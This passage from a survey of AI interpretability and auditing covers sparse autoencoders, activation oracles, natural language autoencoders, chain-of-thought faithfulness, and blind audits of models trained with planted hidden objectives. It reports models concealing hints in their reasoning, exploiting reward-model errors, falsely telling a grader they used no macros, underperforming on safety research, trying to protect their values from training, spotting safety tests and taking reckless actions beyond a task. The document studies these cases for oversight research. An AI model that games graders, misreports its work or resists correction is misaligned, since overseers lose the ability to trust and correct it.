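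The features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label. The label can easily be too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" still scored highly on a common test because the test hardly penalised breadth. A better test uses new texts, including near misses such as "bus stop". Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite experiments in which SAEs trained on randomised language models got similar interpretability scores in several settings, much as some saliency maps looked the same for random networks.

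To test whether a feature affects behaviour, the auditor can set it to zero and run the rest of the model. But replacing h with the edited reconstruction would also add the autoencoder's errors. The auditor should add only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers measure an autoencoder's errors by replacing h with ĥ and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. With the 16-million-feature reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the increase in prediction error with the increase caused by setting all the activations to zero. The second figure is much higher only because zeroing the activations makes the predictions so much worse.

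The share of the variance in h that the reconstruction explains can mislead too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the model Qwen-2.5-7B, and these explained 99.96% of the variance. But nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction in h, and the autoencoders left 33% of the rest unexplained.

These errors don't affect users, because the company keeps using the original model. But they show that the explanation is incomplete, and the missing part may be what the auditor is looking for. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on the reconstruction were significantly worse than probes trained on h at recognising harmful requests that used new jailbreaks.

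A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on the random numbers at the start of training. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The cause was again a single dominant direction in h, which each autoencoder builds from a different set of features. When the researchers removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards,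 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. The reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. An auditor who plans to rely on a feature should check that it reappears in a second autoencoder.

### Where simple probes do better

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use SAE features with five ordinary methods that use h directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline came from the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on separate data. Including SAE probes among the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average result, and it didn't help when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when the labels were noisy or the test texts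 differed in kind from the training texts.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result for harmful requests. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

Simple methods can also be better for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in. Steering with a plain difference of averages scored 84.5, while steering with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the use of SAE features may not fully explain the gap.

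These comparisons favour probes because someone had already chosen the concept and collected labels. The case for SAEs is stronger when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find the formatting differences in their data, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems with simpler tools.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features active at one point in the network. An attribution graph traces how features in earlier layers lead to features in later ones and to the output. For a single prompt, the procedure is roughly this:

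1. Train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input, and so imitate a step of the calculation.
2. Run the prompt and list the active features, along with the errors the transcoders leave.
3. Calculate how much each feature adds directly to each later feature and to the score of the next token. A feature with a value of 2 and a link of weight 0.5 adds 1.
4. Delete the weak links, so that the graph is small enough to read.
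5. Suppress a feature in the original model and check that the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the graph describes the transcoders, which only approximate the model. Large error terms suggest that much of the calculation is missing. The graph also usually takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on, so it doesn't explain why the model draws on them.

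Graphs can contradict what a model writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found cases in which the graph showed Claude 3.5 Haiku inventing plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, though the text gave no sign of this.

### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues start with a copy of the model under audit and train it on about a million examples. In some, the copy answers questions about hidden instructions or classifies a text, and in others it predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. To use it, the auditor does the following:

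1. Run the original model on a prompt and save its activations.
2. Give the oracle a question, such as "What is this person's favourite food?", with a placeholder for each saved activation v.
3. At an early layer, add v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The researchers tested this on models that had learned facts about fictional people. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracle had to find the facts in the activations. It was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It often guessed, because its training never taught it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Asking several times and keeping only the answers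 that agree reduces made-up answers.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes h in English without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild h from it. The pair's reward increases as the rebuilt version gets closer to h, and the rebuilt version eventually explains 60% to 80% of h's variance.

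The descriptions can get details wrong, for example by naming the correct dynasty but a king the text never mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description may be enough to identify an activation without explaining it. Still, the descriptions reveal information missing from the model's output. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model was usually better at naming hidden attributes, such as the native language of an essay's author, from a few NLA descriptions than from the text itself.

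Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the plan existed before the model wrote the second line, but the success rate is too low for an auditor to trust every description.

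### How far to take reverse-engineering

Some researchers hope to describe a network's whole computation in terms that people can check. This would help auditors because a complete description would include any hidden objective, even one that nobody had thought to test for with a probe.

Smith and colleagues make a strong case against expecting this from SAEs. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and are unsure that a single set of true concepts exists. They argue that a method making progress toward such an ambitious goal should already do something useful that simpler methods can't, but they found few convincing examples of SAEs doing so. An approximate understanding may still be enough to catch deception. Their team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

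In an August 2026 study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of odd behaviours that language models had shown on ordinary prompts. They edited the prompts to find what caused each behaviour, then asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change it. Access to activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions, although the same tools had helped in audits of models with planted behaviours. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. An NLA's output included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. However, the predictor could only read activations, not change them, so the study didn't test the causal experiments that provide the best evidence.

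The best reply is that the present failures may be fixable. Smith and colleagues admit that fixable flaws are hard to tell from fundamental ones, and the unstable features in GPT-2 proved largely fixable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113-task comparison, says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues point out that their own oracle is a black box, so users can't inspect the mechanism behind an answer or build on it, as they could with a circuit.

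Even an incomplete reading of a model's internal states can uncover an unsuspected cause of its behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. For now, the most realistic use of these tools in an audit seems to be finding possible explanations that the auditor then confirms by other means.

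### Whether written reasoning mentions the real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this chain of thought without special tools, but it may leave out something that affected the answer or give a reason that did not affect it.

Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours answer B, and the model chooses B, explaining that the drug lowers blood pressure. If the model switches to C when the auditor removes the professor's opinion, that opinion affected its choice. The auditor can then restore the opinion and change the question so that the drug raises blood pressure. If the model now abandons B, the drug's effect also mattered, and the original explanation was incomplete. If it still chooses B but gives a different reason, the original explanation was probably false. An incomplete explanation can still help an auditor, but a false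 one directs the search to the wrong place.

Most experiments test only whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues more often than ordinary models, which rarely do. But in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions.

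In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted only cases in which the model switched to that answer. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

| Model | Keywords, then three AI judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
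|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98 | 90 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 85 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91 | 73 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80 | 57 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75 | 63 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72 | 81 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 67 | 56 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37 | 40 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first in one column and seventh in the other. Even with Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Anthropic reported, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a model conceals its reasons.

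The acknowledgment rate also depended on the type of hint. With Claude as judge, models acknowledged leaked answer keys 79% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would learn nothing about them.

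*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 study from Redwood Research, has the newest measurements, covering 30 models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on hint-based tests because its recent models seemed to ignore hints, but the study found that every model still followed some of them. All 30 were more open about wrong hints than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may arise because a model given a correct hint can also work out the answer independently, but the gap was still 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints about as often as any others and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning, as do Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic, so the full reasoning may have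 mentioned the hints.

A model can also conceal the influence of its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein, and the answers changed accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed extreme insertions 5.1% of the time and plausible ones 35.3% of the time.

Written reasoning can still be useful to an auditor despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can answer a multiple-choice question that contains a hint without reasoning at all, but a long plan to break into a server is harder to carry out without writing any of it down. However, the paper also cites models that keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so a long explanation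 isn't necessarily faithful.

Training could make the reasoning less informative, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. OpenAI says it tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. It has promised to publish tests of how much the reasoning reveals, using methods that Guan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

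An auditor should therefore ask for the full reasoning instead of a summary, and combine it with readings of the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting whether a model would use a hint. Probes did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. If a probe detects a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention, the auditor can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

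## Testing whether audits find planted objectives

When an auditor concludes that a chatbot flatters people because it learned to pursue high ratings, nobody can look up whether that is correct. Researchers deal with this problem much as they did with the watermarked bird photos. They plant a behaviour in a language model, train the model not to reveal it, and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

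### A model that tries to please its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, a blind audit run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The objective they planted in a chatbot was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which companies use to train chatbots. A reward model is a second AI that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores, so it can learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

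The researchers invented 52 such errors, one of which was giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that, according to the documents, reward models give them high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

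Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had different levels of access to it, and all but one received a representative sample of its training data. After investigating freely for a time, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The model gave many odd replies in ordinary conversation, but these conversations did not reveal why. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The auditors also wrote the opening of a reply for it, worded as its private notes on what to leave out, and it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

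Three teams got the right answer by finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 errors. They could then read the full list there or prompt the model to list every error in reward models it could. The team without training data failed, but this can't show how much the data mattered, because it was only one team and may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic also warns that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains the fault in a real model.

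### What the autoencoders found and what the data gave away

The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature was most active on training texts about errors in reward models.

The feature may have led to the crucial training data only because it matched the topic, not because it extracted a secret from the model. Anthropic's researchers later typed the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning, and found the data equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

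The SAE was more useful when the question and the answer had no topic in common. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text, the search returns more recipes. But the researchers found features about errors in reward models among those active while the model wrote the recipe. They also switched these features on and off and found that the features were partly responsible for the chocolate, which a search can't show.

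Even here the training data helped, because the researchers had trained the SAE on the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a later experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents repeated the audit. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the audited model's data, but failed with one trained on text without the documents. An outside auditor who gets a model's weights but not its training data would have only the second kind of SAE.

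Marks and colleagues also compared eight auditing techniques (nine by another count in Anthropic's post), some of which need neither the model's weights nor its training data. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it wasn't trained to keep secrets in that role. This revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model was asked to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. To have a 90% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need about 190 user messages or 20 continued descriptions. The auditor would still have to recognise that sample as revealing, which is easier for someone who already knows what the model is hiding.

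Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They tried each technique 100 times, and both almost never revealed the aim. The results from the original model are therefore weak evidence of how well these techniques work in general.

The replication used a standard SAE that had not been trained on the made-up documents. One of its features activated on those documents and also when the model exploited several of the errors, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. This suggests that an SAE can detect a planted objective without special training. But in the unmodified Llama, the feature activated mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have suggested a link to reward models.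 The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped in a blind audit, which they didn't run.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They gave AI agents different sets of tools for auditing a variant of the original planted model. The tools included an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, both trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour described there as a known bias of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model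 errors.

This is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internal states can make up for missing training data. However, the NLA started as a copy of the planted model, so some of what it wrote could have come from what the copy had learned from the documents. That makes a description weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment, though the method is no less useful to an auditor with the weights, who could make the same copy. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual errors but not reward models.

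Agents also did worse with all the training data than with only the pretraining text, which contained the documents. Those with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on one model with a planted objective can't show which of them work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each version learned its behaviour from either documents about it or example conversations, then received either weaker or stronger training not to admit it.

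The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a real auditor who was right once in ten would also have given the owner nine wrong guesses to investigate.

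| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second AI | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a second AI | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
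| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. This tool was most successful on models that had learned from documents, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Continuing raw text is close to what the document-trained models did in training, so the tool may have succeeded partly by making them reproduce their documents.

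The five tools that read or change a model's internal states were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training, these tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. Honesty steering lowered the average by scoring 11 points below plain chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering helped most. The logit lens and SAEs added little on any type of model.

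The gain disappeared on harder models. For conversation-trained models with the weaker training, the internal tools changed the average by less than a point. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

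SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. The planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when a user asked about specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers picked this case from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The features' relevance to the planted behaviour makes the result more convincing than the count alone. Even here, other tools did better than SAEs. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the tools that use a second AI succeeded in 15 each.

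### Why an accurate tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 of the models, checking whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to improve the agent's success. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it means an auditor shouldn't choose a tool just because its output is accurate.

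The agent often hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. A second AI helped by automatically running many varied prompts, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

A tool can also distract the agent. One configuration supplied summaries of test conversations from Petri, a program that looks for misbehaviour in AI models. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. About half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The summaries did help the agent find planted deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using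 plain chat. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models confess to faults they didn't have.

Even good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Checking a hypothesis is much easier than forming one, and an auditor with a list of feature labels still has to do most of the work of forming it.

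The gap may be smaller for a better auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, far weaker than the best available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tool setup to matter less as agents improve. The gap may also depend on the form of the output, since an NLA's description gives a possible cause in a sentence, while a feature about programming formats is only a clue.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

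These success rates can only carry over to ordinary models if planted behaviours resemble those that arise on their own. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An auditor can run the original and the modified model on unrelated web pages, subtract one set of activations from the other, and decode the difference into words about the planted topic. A behaviour that emerged gradually over a whole training run may not leave such a compact trace.

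Planting an objective can also damage a model, which makes an auditing tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models in which other researchers had hidden a rule, such as when to advise buying a car. The quality of these models' ordinary conversation was about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Both measures improved when Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The logit lens's ability to reveal the rule improved most in the models that regained the most general ability.

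In 19 models with harmless planted habits, they also found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, and in the car experiment the link was significant for the logit lens, one of nine tools tested. But these results make it risky to dismiss a tool because it failed on a badly damaged model.

Wang and colleagues then planted behaviours that a medical model could plausibly pick up from its training data. One model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chooses lower doses for Asian patients. To keep these models close to the original, the researchers averaged the weights from before and after planting. These models are a more realistic test for anyone auditing a hospital's system. An AI auditor's success again depended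 on how well the altered model had kept its normal abilities.

Some behaviour that nobody planted resembles the planted kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and used the difference between the original and edited versions to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. However, the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, unlike the broad aim of pleasing graders that Marks and colleagues planted.

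Other real cases are also less tidy than a planted objective. The examples in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) include Claude Fable 5.2 trying to steer its training to preserve its values and GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research. The post calls these "sparks of scheming", elements of reasoning or motivation that don't add up to a coherent hidden plan. An auditor trained to look for one root cause behind 52 behaviours could miss such fragments or read them as more coherent than they are.

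Models with planted behaviours also have faults that nobody planted, which complicates scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had. An agent that found one of these but missed the planted behaviour would count as having failed, though a real client would want to know about the quirk.

### Internal evidence in assessments of real models

By 2026, Anthropic was using these methods to assess new models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's safety report, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical investigative tools. No one had planted anything in this model, so the investigators had to check the tools' results in other ways.

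Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An auditor couldn't tell from the reply alone whether the model had misread the result or chosen to hide the discrepancy.

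The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote its report, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The evidence for the earlier calculation is good because two methods agree, but the evidence that there was no plan is weaker because an NLA's descriptions can leave things out.

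Internal evidence made Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour look worse. The model had been told to complete a task without using macros (small stored programs), but it used one anyway and added a line saying it had used none. The NLA's descriptions suggested that its reasoning considered how a grader would see the work and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's visible output, so an auditor who read the work carefully could have caught the false statement but would have had to guess the motive.

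According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, this was part of a pattern. Internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed none of them. Anthropic had tested the model for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it as an agent. About 12 kinds of assessment, run in parallel, found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most worrying behaviours.

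Anthropic also used SAE features to choose which training transcripts people should read. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes a program that flagged transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its activity. The program found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label doesn't show that the model felt guilty, and a top-1% rule will flag something even in harmless transcripts. The program is useful because it directs readers to a few transcripts out of far more than anyone could read.

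Internal evidence may be most useful for judging the tests themselves, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could have used for blackmail. It declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention suspecting a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

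To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description suggested the model was aware of being tested. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never said it suspected a test. In a sample of real coding sessions, 2 out of 50 (4%) met the standard.

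The method is sensitive to mistakes because it counts a transcript if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the judging program wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts, so rates just above that are weak evidence of awareness. The researchers' other checks are more convincing. Measured awareness generally fell when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test. The method also misses cases, since on the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

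Later system cards report similar findings. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, published the same month, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. These actions were visible in the model's behaviour, but internal analysis indicated that the model was aware of breaking the rules at the time, which made the actions harder to excuse as misunderstandings.

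Other companies are trying to detect such behaviour while a model is working. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a reward, and probes that can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A signal that accompanies cheating need not mean that the model knows it is cheating, but a reliable signal would be enough for monitoring.

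None of these methods has replaced observing a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this in August, two months after the system card.

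In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing recent incidents. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 included another set of white-box tests and an evaluation of whether the model tries to protect its goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk remains low.

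## Whether explanations help people catch errors, and whether testing is enough

Anthropic's investigators had the job of finding faults in a model, but a doctor who receives a diagnosis with a heatmap has a patient to treat and perhaps a minute to decide whether the model is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This guidance assumes that people who see the logic will notice mistakes, and researchers have tested that assumption.

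### An apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

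People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predicted price.

To test whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Contrary to the expectation that transparency helps, participants who could see the model's weights made smaller corrections to this price than those who could not. The test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about a third of a standard deviation in the second, which used lower prices.

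In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, at about a third of a standard deviation. It did not return among people who saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. A warning also mattered in the study of dog-breed classifiers.

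The same weights helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the three-bathroom apartment, which they acknowledge would have been harder with a black box. So a readable model can help someone searching for its weaknesses and still hinder someone pricing a single apartment. A bank could have an auditor read the model in advance, then give its loan officers warnings about unusual applicants instead of the full formula. The study's participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and experts with more at stake might use the weights better.

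### Clinicians and a biased model

In an online survey, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. The table gives the change in accuracy from a baseline of 73%, in percentage points.

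| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly did not recover the full loss.

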